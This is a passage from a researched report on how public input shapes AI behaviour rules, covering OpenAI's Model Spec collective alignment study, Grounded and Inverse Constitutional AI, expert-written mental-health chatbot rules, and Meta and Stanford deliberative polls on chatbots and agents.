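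In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritized avoiding direct harm and tended to pass replies that did so. Another objected that a safe reply can be so cold that "the person closes the chat", which is almost exactly Ben's worry. So experts may not settle the empirical question either. A third gave 92 per cent of replies the same low mark for professional boundaries, largely because the chatbot did not remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Whether it should give that reminder depends partly on what people think a chatbot's role should be, so better predictions alone can't answer the question.

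Jafari and colleagues did not give their psychiatrists a list of publicly approved goals. Such a list might have brought the psychiatrists' ratings closer together. Clinicians agree more in some other evaluations. OpenAI reports that the experts who reviewed its models' replies agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. But clinicians can still disagree completely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), 27.5 per cent of the 229 disagreements were between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", making this the most common type of disagreement.

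Even experts who agreed on every prediction would have to make value judgements. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, examines the same division of labour in government, where politicians set goals and independent bodies such as central banks choose the means. He argues that because evidence is never certain, experts must decide which kind of mistake they would rather risk. For example, they might write a rule about when a chatbot should urge someone to call an ambulance. A rule that is too sensitive will alarm people who are safe and perhaps stop them from confiding again, while one that is too strict will miss people in danger. Experts can estimate how often each mistake would happen, but they can't determine from their expertise alone how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency.

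Fjørtoft concludes that experts' decisions need more democratic input as uncertainty grows and mistakes become more serious. By this standard, leaving the rules to experts is reasonable for a question about the symptoms of depression, where the main task is giving accurate information. It is much harder to defend for responses to a suicidal user, when the evidence is poor and a mistake can be fatal.

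### Seven experts from one field

Seven people who trained in the same field may also share assumptions, such as that people should usually be directed to professional treatment. If so, their averaged scores would look like independent confirmation even though they partly reflected those assumptions. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 workshops in which nine American experts in clinical psychology wrote mental-health rules for OpenAI. The group resolved disagreements quickly. This may show the value of discussion, but a group that also included crisis-line workers and people who had survived a suicide attempt might have taken longer.

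People outside the profession can also have better evidence on some questions, as in the young interviewee's complaint about the automatic "call this number" reply. *Chain of Alignment* treats the public mainly as a source of goals, so it has no clear way to use such evidence when experts write the rules.

The experts in the OpenAI workshops had no model that followed their draft rules, so they could not see how a model would apply them. One expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence". Feng and colleagues later built a tool that lets experts try a draft rule on sample conversations as they write it. The tool would catch many badly worded rules, but it can't show what happens to users afterwards.

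Konya and colleagues suggest that more capable AI systems could eventually replace the experts. In their test, GPT-4's judgments of the rules' effects matched the human experts' about as well as a single expert's did, but less well than the combined judgments of several experts. A better predictor would help with Ana and Ben's disagreement. But relying on it would also leave the AI to choose which mistakes to risk, unless someone gave that choice back to the public. A developer could do this by publishing the experts' forecasts for two competing rules and asking people which result they would prefer. For example, one rule might lead to more calls to helplines, and the other to more users who keep talking.

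## OpenAI's Model Spec study: inferring rule changes from ranked responses

*Chain of Alignment* asked the public for goals and left the rules to experts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a less direct method, asking about 1,000 people to rank chatbot replies. It then inferred from the rankings how they would want to change the Model Spec, a rulebook the company was already using for its products.

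When OpenAI published the first version of the Spec in May 2024, it invited public feedback for two weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Model Spec aims to guide AI behavior*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic* describes a team that OpenAI formed to collect public feedback and build it into its systems. Before the February 2025 version, around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies. These pilots led to "some modifications", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which acknowledges that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

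### What participants ranked

About a third of the participants in the August 2025 study lived in the United States. The rest lived in 18 other countries, with an average of fewer than 40 people in each. All participants had to be able to read English, but they could write their reasons in their native language.

OpenAI showed participants invented user requests, not the Spec itself. It based the requests on 12 principles from the February 2025 version that it considered open to subjective judgement, including expressing uncertainty, being empathetic and not responding with erotica. One user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead, asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* records a third request, for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini.

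Each request came with four possible replies. Three represented different realistic opinions about the best answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote the fourth. Participants worked through 5 to 20 requests, ranking the replies to each one and explaining their choices in writing. They then rated a rubric, or list of criteria for a good reply. They scored each of its six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

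*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the OpenAI team, kept 986 requests after removing unusable material, with an average of about 17 participants for each. It therefore covers many situations with few participants for each, whereas the moral graph trial asked 500 people about three situations.

### How the Model Spec Ranker works

To assess whether participants agreed with the Spec, OpenAI compared their rankings with one based on the Spec. It gave the Spec and the same four replies to a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, and had the model rank the replies according to the Spec.

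Suppose a user asks for a speech in favour of an election candidate. The rankings below are invented. The last column shows how the ranker might respond if OpenAI reworded the rule on political content.

| Reply | Participant | Ranker, current wording | Ranker, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive speech | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| List of the candidate's strengths | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Balanced summary of the race | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
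| Refusal | 4th | 4th | 4th |

Four replies can be compared in six pairs. Under the current wording, the participant and the ranker agree on only three of the six pairs (50 per cent), because they agree only that each of the other replies is better than the refusal. Under the new wording, they disagree only about whether the list or the summary is better, so agreement rises to five of the six pairs (83 per cent).

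### What 80 per cent agreement means

On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time when it ran on GPT-5 Thinking. This figure probably refers to pairs of replies, as in the example. Two random rankings would then agree half the time, so 80 per cent is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds. Chance agreement would be 25 per cent if the figure referred to the first choice among four replies, and about 4 per cent if it referred to their complete order.

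No ranker could agree with participants 100 per cent of the time, because participants disagree with one another. If 70 per cent of people prefer one reply to another, a ranker can agree with at most 70 per cent of them on that pair. Comparing the ranker with the crowd's average order avoids this limit but hides minority views. In Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up, their scoring method predicted individual choices in a little over 60 per cent of pairs, but it matched the crowd's combined order in about 75 per cent.

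The result also depends on the model doing the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. It might therefore agree with people fairly often even without the Spec. A simple control would be to have the same model rank the replies without the Spec, or with another company's rules. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would reflect the model's training much more than the content of the Spec.

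Many of the rules leave a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI's example is a sentence telling the model to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". One reader might rank the persuasive speech first because of that sentence, while another might stress "generally" and prefer the summary. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set principles against one another. They found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading. OpenAI's staff could give an authoritative interpretation in some cases, but not for the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the method needs.

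*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using models as judges, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79 per cent for following OpenAI's published rules. This score measures something different from the 80 per cent in the public study, which concerns whether people prefer the replies that the rules favour, whatever OpenAI's models do in practice.

### Where people disagreed with the Spec

To compare agreement across the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade each conversation's relevance to each section, and counted only conversations with the top grade. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity, honesty about uncertainty and not overstepping. Disagreements clustered around what the chatbot may say: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

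At least two of these areas involve rules at the Spec's highest level of authority, which OpenAI then called the platform level. Developers and users cannot override these rules. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules on political manipulation and erotica among the platform rules of February 2025. OpenAI said it would be less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules, so some of the rules participants disagreed with most were also among the hardest for them to change.

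### Two ways of drafting an edit

OpenAI focused on the largest gaps between the participants' views and the ranker's order, and on preferences that participants broadly shared. It tried two ways of turning these into new wording, one of which was a fully automated loop with four steps.

1. A reasoning model looks for patterns in the disagreements, using the rankings and the participants' written reasons.
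2. It proposes an edit to the Spec.
3. The ranker applies the edited Spec and ranks the replies again.
4. The loop keeps the edits that bring the ranker's order closer to the participants'.

This treats the Spec as something to optimise. If agreement means agreement on pairs, the quantity to raise is:

agreement = pairs that the ranker and the participants order alike / all pairs compared

In the example above, the new wording would pass because agreement rose from 50 to 83 per cent. The researchers gave the proposing model conversations either in large batches, which helps it find broad patterns, or one at a time, which lets it consider subtle points. The two methods produced largely overlapping proposals.

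A weakness of this loop is that it selects edits by their effect on the ranker. A phrase might change how GPT-5 Thinking ranks responses without changing how a person, or the next model, interprets the rule. OpenAI warns that results can vary with the underlying model. An edit might also fit peculiarities of the conversations that inspired it, so a fair test would use requests that were not used in the search.

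In the second approach, the human-first loop, a researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or were unrelated to the intent behind each change. The researcher apparently inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. But a researcher can read only so many explanations, and checking whether reasons given about one reply support a general rule is, in OpenAI's words, "not an exact science". A later method, Grounded Constitutional AI, draws its principles mainly from such written reasons.

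### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, sorting them into clarifications, which brought the wording into line with the Spec's existing intent, and changes of principle. They weighed each proposal against safety policy, changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably infer what a user intends. The research team revised the proposals by hand during these discussions.

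OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted and the reasons it refused two others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same three outcomes. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows what happened to them.

| Proposal | Decision in August 2025 | Reason | Spec of October 2025 |
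|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its topic | Adopted | The existing wording was unclear | New wording included |
| Allow more tailored political content | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still barred |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work | Still barred, with exceptions such as artistic contexts |

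The old text already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text adds that this applies "regardless of the political topic or the subject of the political content", for instance a specific politician or party. That sentence appears in the October version, which includes an example of the chatbot writing a persuasive speech for "Candidate X". The participants helped to clarify an existing permission. OpenAI's separate usage policies still prohibited political campaigning, so a campaign could not rely on the new sentence alone.

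The ban on tailored persuasion stayed at the highest level, which OpenAI had by then renamed "root". In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot should give him relevant information and general arguments for the opponent, but not tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise anyone could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This is a good reason for caution, but a participant comparing four replies to the father could easily miss it.

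OpenAI disagreed less with the public about erotica. In a note in the October Spec, it explained that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version, and that it was exploring how to allow one in age-appropriate settings. The study added evidence for a change OpenAI already intended to make. That same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, reports that the company's advisory council on well-being asked it to reconsider. The executive in the headline denies the discrimination claim, and OpenAI says her views on the feature were unrelated to her dismissal.

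The October Spec also contains an example on the third area of disagreement. It lets the chatbot argue that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, because pseudoscientific practices are open to criticism. The example may have come from the study, but the only evidence is the shared subject.

### Why a ranking does not determine a rule

Suppose most participants ranked an explicit version of the honeymoon novella first. They might think the chatbot should write erotica for any adult, or only for adults who have proved their age, or that it should respect the phrase "explicit language OK" in this request. Some might just have found that version the best written. These views all produce the same ranking but lead to different rules. Participants' written reasons can rule out some of them, but few people explaining why they preferred a story will also say how a company should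 check ages.

Showing people concrete replies avoids the vagueness of some principles in the Public constitution, but someone else then has to generalise from the examples. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviour in isolation. For instance, they could rank replies containing erotica without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Better inference from the rankings cannot show how participants would have judged trade-offs they never considered.

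Participants also never saw the final proposals. OpenAI admits that its interpretation may therefore not match what participants meant, and that checking would require asking people directly about each change and its effects. This looks feasible, since 685 of the original participants came back to rank new replies for the follow-up study. For each change, OpenAI could have shown them the old and new wording, two requests it would affect, and the main argument against it. The second-round vote in *Chain of Alignment* was a similar safeguard.

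Such a vote would have been most useful for the refusals. If participants still wanted tailored political content after reading about mass manipulation, OpenAI would have faced a conflict with its public. If they changed their minds, it could have shown public support for its refusal. Instead, the staff who identified the risk also decided how much it mattered (see "Living constitutions and citizen councils: who may decide and revise").

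### What the participants' criteria add

OpenAI released the data in August 2025, and the only substantial analysis since appears to be its own. In the January 2026 follow-up, Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria instead of the rankings to find out why people preferred one reply to another. They published a full set of about 15,000 criteria and a "core" set with up to four for each request.

With the full set, a reply earns points for every criterion it satisfies:

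points for a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The total is then divided by the highest score a reply could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only gradually. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion had only one rating. A ready-made criterion that everyone rated would therefore have about twice the weight of a participant's criterion with the same average rating, although participants probably rated their own criteria highly.

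The core set is easier to use but leaves out disagreement. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes one criterion that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another that it should include relevant Islamic context. Neither is in the core set, whose criteria include a neutral tone and cited evidence. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

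To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, rank new replies to 140 of the requests. Both newcomers and returning participants preferred the higher-scoring reply more often than chance would predict, so the criteria help predict other people's preferences. The predictions were more accurate when the scores differed more. But the test concerned replies to particular requests, so it does not show that OpenAI could combine the criteria into a general rule that participants would accept.

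### Public input and the Spec in 2026

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI still credits public feedback with many changes since the first version. The feedback came through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs". OpenAI also says it is investing in collective alignment, but it does not connect any particular edit to that work. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

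On 29 October, OpenAI made its largest revision of the year, reorganising the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company wanted to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining under human oversight. The additions listed in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) include guidance on using a person's history and on supporting human correction of the model. thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

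No documentation shows that a public-input study contributed to this reorganisation. Earlier participants may have influenced passages that OpenAI carried over, but nothing published links their answers to the choice of the five values or to any of the new guidance. After publishing the values, OpenAI invited comments on them and on the trade-offs between them.

The revision also left less for a future study of this kind to decide. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because, Infobae reports, it thinks the form of an answer should depend on each user's preferences, language and culture. A survey can still help set the starting point for new users, but the model is then supposed to learn from each user. Objectivity remains a firmer default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem likely to welcome it.

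## Grounded Constitutional AI: extracting principles from people's written reasons

Public consultations produce far more text than fits in a constitution, and sorting it by hand, as in Collective Constitutional AI, would hardly work with a million participants. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which automates most of this sorting. GCAI turns people's written reasons and general statements about AI into a short constitution, which had ten principles in the paper's test. It builds on an earlier method that used only people's choices.

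### Guessing principles from choices

The earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), or ICAI, reverses Constitutional AI. It starts with pairs of replies and people's choices between them, then searches in five steps for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
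2. Software groups similar proposals.
3. It keeps one proposal at random from each group.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, picking the reply that fits it better or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. Software drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

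Findeis and colleagues tested the method by reversing a set of human choices, so that the model would not match most of them by default. On new pairs, GPT-4o matched 66 per cent of the reversed choices with the constitution and 27 per cent without it. The constitution did not improve results on the original choices, because GPT-4o already agreed with most people. A high score on ordinary data may therefore have little to do with the principles.

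*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), a later revision, found that the proposed principles were also often too narrow, tailored to the single comparison they came from. It keeps the most central proposal in each group instead of a random one.

### Why one choice fits several principles

Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask for clarification. The first asks the user to rephrase the message in English, as if it were in a foreign language. The second is longer, names the two unclear words and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second.

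A model given only this choice might infer that chatbots should give more detail, or that they should say exactly what they don't understand. The annotator, however, wrote about tone. The first reply seemed "a little snarky" and its request for English seemed dismissive, while the second reply seemed more open to a playful message. As with the rankings in OpenAI's study, all of these principles fit the same choice.

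Collecting more choices helps only if some of them distinguish between the possible explanations, for instance by pairing a long, rude reply with a short, kind one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's predicted chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Sustainability was apparently irrelevant to what the users had asked, so it would be misleading to read the pattern as a value.

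Written reasons reduce the guesswork, although people can't always explain their own choices. Movva and colleagues used software to find features in the replies without using people's written explanations. A language model then compared 5,000 explanations of those replies with the features. About 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one feature, compared with 33 per cent when the researchers substituted random features. The explanations therefore carry information about the choices, but many were too brief or too vague to match any feature.

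### Reactions to replies and general statements

GCAI derives "contextual" principles from people's reasons for preferring one AI reply to another, and "general" principles from their statements about how AI should behave, whatever the task. Bell and colleagues took these statements from PRISM, a dataset whose participants wrote them before talking to any of its models (see "How participants, questions and discussion shape the resulting norms").

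Reactions can reveal preferences about tone and style that few people would think of in advance. But they depend on what the annotators happened to see. If a chatbot never insults anyone, nobody has a reason to ask it to be respectful, and dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7 per cent of the reasons and 11.5 per cent of the general statements, and words about safety appeared in 2.5 per cent of the reasons and 10.7 per cent of the general statements. Directness came up more often in the reasons, at 14.2 per cent, than in the general statements, at 8.3 per cent.

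The reasons also reflected instructions given to the annotators, not just their own values. They came from a dataset by the chip company Nvidia, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Its paid annotators were told to rank replies by how well they followed the user's request, then by correctness, formatting and clarity. When a question had no definite answer, they were to prefer the reply that expressed uncertainty. A principle about accuracy drawn from these reasons may therefore partly restate Nvidia's instruction.

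### From thousands of sentences to ten principles

GCAI first turns the text into candidate principles. A language model rewrites each reason as a general rule and splits each statement into separate ideas. For example, one person wanted a chatbot that is friendly, avoids "vile or unethical responses" and remembers past conversations, and the model split this into three candidates. The third describes a product feature, and moderators removed requests of that kind in Collective Constitutional AI.

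Software then converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together. For contextual principles, it merges neighbouring candidates into groups until the remaining groups are too far apart to merge. Unlike k-means, which Polis and ICAI use, this method does not require choosing the number of groups beforehand. General principles go through a different procedure, described below.

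Next, a language model writes one sentence summarising the five candidates nearest the centre of each group. When Bell and colleagues had it summarise whole groups, it sometimes wrote long lists of details for the large ones. The shorter summaries are easier to use, but they leave out the candidates at the edge of a group, and the final wording may be something no participant wrote.

The last step is scoring. For a contextual principle, a language model applies the summary to the original pairs of replies, and the score is:

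accuracy = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all 10 of its relevant comparisons scores 10/19, or 0.53, while one that is right in 140 of 200 scores 140/209, or 0.67.

General statements have no replies to predict, so the software scores each group by how close together its members are:

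mean squared distance = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

Here each d is one candidate's distance from the centre of its group, and a lower score is better. The constitution consists of the five best contextual principles and the five best general principles.

### Giving minority views a place

For general statements, GCAI uses a method from *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019). Chen and colleagues give the example of placing three public parks to serve two dense towns and a sprawling suburb, each with a third of the residents. The towns are close to each other and far from the suburb. Minimising the total squared distance, as k-means tries to do, puts two parks in the suburb and leaves the towns to share one. Under the proportional rule, any third of the residents can claim a park, so each place gets one.

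More generally, with n points and k centres, any n/k points are entitled to a centre that would be closer to each of them than its current one. Chen and colleagues' algorithm expands a circle around every possible centre at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k unassigned points, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns the points to it. An exact solution doesn't always exist, but the algorithm guarantees that no other centre would be more than about 2.4 times closer for every member of a group that size.

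Bell and colleagues set the minimum group size at three, so if three people write almost the same sentence about access for disabled users, their idea should get its own group even if hundreds write about accuracy. The researchers use this method only for general statements because the people who wrote them chose what to say. Annotators could react only to the prompts they were given, so their reasons may not include their most serious concerns.

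The "proportional" guarantee ensures that each large enough group gets a centre, but not that its share of the centres matches its size. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with 10,000 people at one point, 1,000 at another and 11 centres, the rule allows ten centres for the smaller group and one for the larger. GCAI also splits statements before grouping them, so a person who lists five ideas counts five times.

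The final selection then undoes much of the protection. GCAI keeps only the five general groups with the lowest mean squared distance, whatever their size. Three nearly identical sentences at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 from their centre score 0.02, so they rank ahead of thirty differently worded sentences at a distance of 0.4, which score 0.16. The first group may rank higher only because its members used similar words. Rules that select statements by votes can give groups a share in the final list itself (see "How selection rules and training objectives weigh disagreement").

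Bell and colleagues call this score a "soft proxy for consensus", but statements with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared sentences with their paraphrases and with their negations. Even when people had judged the paraphrase almost equivalent, the embedding models placed the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase in about 23 per cent of cases. Cao did not test the model GCAI uses. If it has the same weakness, "AI should give political opinions" and "AI should not give political opinions" could end up in one group and count as consensus.

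### How people judged the two constitutions

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 US adults through Prolific to compare a GCAI constitution with one made by ICAI. Of these, 51 saw both constitutions in full. They said which they preferred for themselves and which they preferred for governing AI used by the US population. They also compared the constitutions on three other criteria, including consensus (whether a diverse community could reasonably accept the constitution) and coherence (whether its principles were free of contradictions).

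| Question | Chose GCAI | Chose ICAI | Tie | GCAI's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% |
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| Governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% |
| Consensus | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% |

These differences are large, even though the 80 per cent figure for personal preference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. GCAI's advantage was smallest on consensus, the criterion closest to public acceptance, where about half of all participants chose it.

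Only GCAI had the general statements from PRISM, so the comparison does not show that written reasons made the constitution better. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI, and these subjects were much more common in PRISM. Adding the same five general principles to ICAI's five best would have isolated the effect of the reasons.

ICAI's list was also a weak baseline. About half of its ten principles call for detailed, elaborate or comprehensive answers, much like the wrong guess in the "flurk" example, and none mentions harm or bias. GCAI's list includes avoiding "false or harmful information" and acting impartially.

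### Single principles and whole lists

The other 50 participants rated six principles each, three from each constitution, on a five-point scale. They did not prefer GCAI's principles, which averaged 4.44 for personal agreement, compared with 4.57 for ICAI's, a difference of 0.13 with a margin of error of 0.17. ICAI's principles also scored slightly higher on the other eight measures. The largest gap was on fairness, where ICAI's scored 4.33 and GCAI's 4.08. Bell and colleagues report this as the only significant difference, although the difference they print for faithfulness (resistance to distortion) is also larger than its margin of error.

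Bell and colleagues conclude that people's opinion of a constitution depends on more than their opinions of its individual principles. Repetition and gaps probably explain much of this result. "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" sounds fine on its own, but less so in a list with four similar principles and nothing about safety. The survey format may also have contributed, because choosing between two lists brings out differences that disappear when nearly every principle scores above four out of five.

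In consultations where people vote on one statement at a time, as in Collective Constitutional AI, the votes can't show that the list has left out something important. *Chain of Alignment* avoided this problem by also having participants vote on the whole list of objectives.

### Training a model on each constitution

Bell and colleagues then trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each constitution. The two versions had almost the same benchmark results. The GCAI model answered 62.4 per cent of MMLU's general-knowledge questions correctly, and the ICAI model 62.1 per cent. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, the GCAI model's accuracy was 42.3 per cent and the ICAI model's was 42.7 per cent, and their bias scores were also nearly equal.

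The two models differed more on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the GCAI model's replies and 37 per cent of the ICAI model's. They labelled the replies themselves to avoid exposing survey participants to the material, so this evidence is less independent than the benchmarks. But the result makes sense, because a grader that has to choose the reply that "directly answers the user's specific request" may well favour the one that helps with a dangerous request.

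### Predicting choices is not public support

A principle can predict people's choices very well even if they wouldn't endorse it. Findeis and colleagues found that a preference for numbered lists predicted 73 per cent of the relevant choices in one dataset. On the public comparison site LMArena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a reply's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and users often chose toxic content instead. "Never refuse" would therefore predict these users' choices well, but they might not want it as a rule for everyone's chatbot.

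The scores also depend partly on the model that applies the principles. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same ICAI principles in two ways. They had a language model read the whole list and choose a reply, and they separately took a majority vote across the individual principles. The two methods agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Different models agreed about 73 per cent of the time on which reply a relevant principle favoured, compared with 81 per cent when the same model judged twice. Rewriting weak principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78 per cent, so clearer wording removed only some of the ambiguity.

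Bell and colleagues accept that their scores are not "valid expressions of support from stakeholders", because the people whose words went into GCAI never saw the resulting principles. They describe the constitution as a candidate that the affected public should discuss and ratify before a developer uses it. Their survey did not ratify it, because it asked a separate group to compare two lists.

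## Deliberative polls on how chatbots and agents should behave

GCAI produces a draft constitution for the public to discuss, but an ordinary survey about that draft would mostly collect first impressions. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the population answers the same questions before and after studying and discussing the subject. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, introduced the method in the 1990s to estimate what a population would think if it considered an issue under good conditions. Since 2023, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta have used it to ask how chatbots should behave and, later, to ask the same about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

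### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll has five steps.

1. A polling company recruits a sample of the population and surveys it.
2. Participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, with a moderator who expresses no opinions.
4. Each group writes questions, which a panel of experts answers in front of everyone. Discussions and expert sessions usually alternate.
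5. Participants answer the survey again.

Participants do not have to agree on anything or persuade anyone, and they give their final opinions in a survey instead of a show of hands. This should reduce the pressure to conform. STELA's focus groups also brought out people's reasons, but a deliberative poll has enough participants to estimate how common each opinion is.

The Meta forums took place by video on a Stanford platform built by Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong. Their paper, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), describes how the software manages the queue of speakers and privately encourages quiet participants to speak (see "AI mediators and AI representatives in group discussion"). It also reports a Finnish trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person, in a video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator.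 Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

A control group takes both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. People's answers can change between surveys because of the news, or because the first survey made them think. The control group shows how large such changes are, so researchers can subtract them:

net change = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

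If participants' average rating falls by 1 point and the control group's falls by 0.4, the estimated effect of the whole event is a net change of −0.6 points. This comparison cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the discussion, because the control group had none of them.

### Three forums on generative AI

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Control group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
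| Meta, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 | 38 proposals on chatbots |
| Meta, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 | 19 proposals on agents |
| Industry-wide, November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | No figure in the announcement | Uses of agents and safeguards |

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest figures, which are for 2023. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. The organisers randomly assigned those who were interested to the forum or the control group. Of those invited to the forum, 39 per cent took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey.

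This difference weakens the comparison, since people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who fill in another questionnaire. In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 ratings before the event. Chang and colleagues reply that the differences were small and that both groups were on the same side of each issue.

The largest net change in Germany was a rise of 1.01 points in support for relying on sources from the user's national organisations. Participants' average rose from 5.32 to 5.80 on a 0–10 scale, while the control group's fell from 6.02 to 5.49. About half the net change came from this fall, among people who had not taken part in the discussions. The two groups may have differed by chance in the first survey and then moved back towards each other.

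Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes five separate national deliberations in the 2024 forum. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, summarises the results. Participants preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behaviour, rather than having memory on by default or being asked only once. They also wanted agents to tell users when the agents were picking up on emotional cues. After the discussions, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive.

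Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the industry-wide forum. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. The announcement gives no ratings from before and after the discussions, so it doesn't show how far opinion moved.

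### Two proposals about personal data

Opinion responded differently on two of the 2023 proposals, although both concern the use of personal data. Under the first, chatbots should use past conversations to offer the best user experience "even if the user is not informed". Under the second, they should use additional data, such as the user's online activity, to personalise interactions. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

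| Proposal and country | Participants, before → after | Controls, before → after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, user not informed: Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
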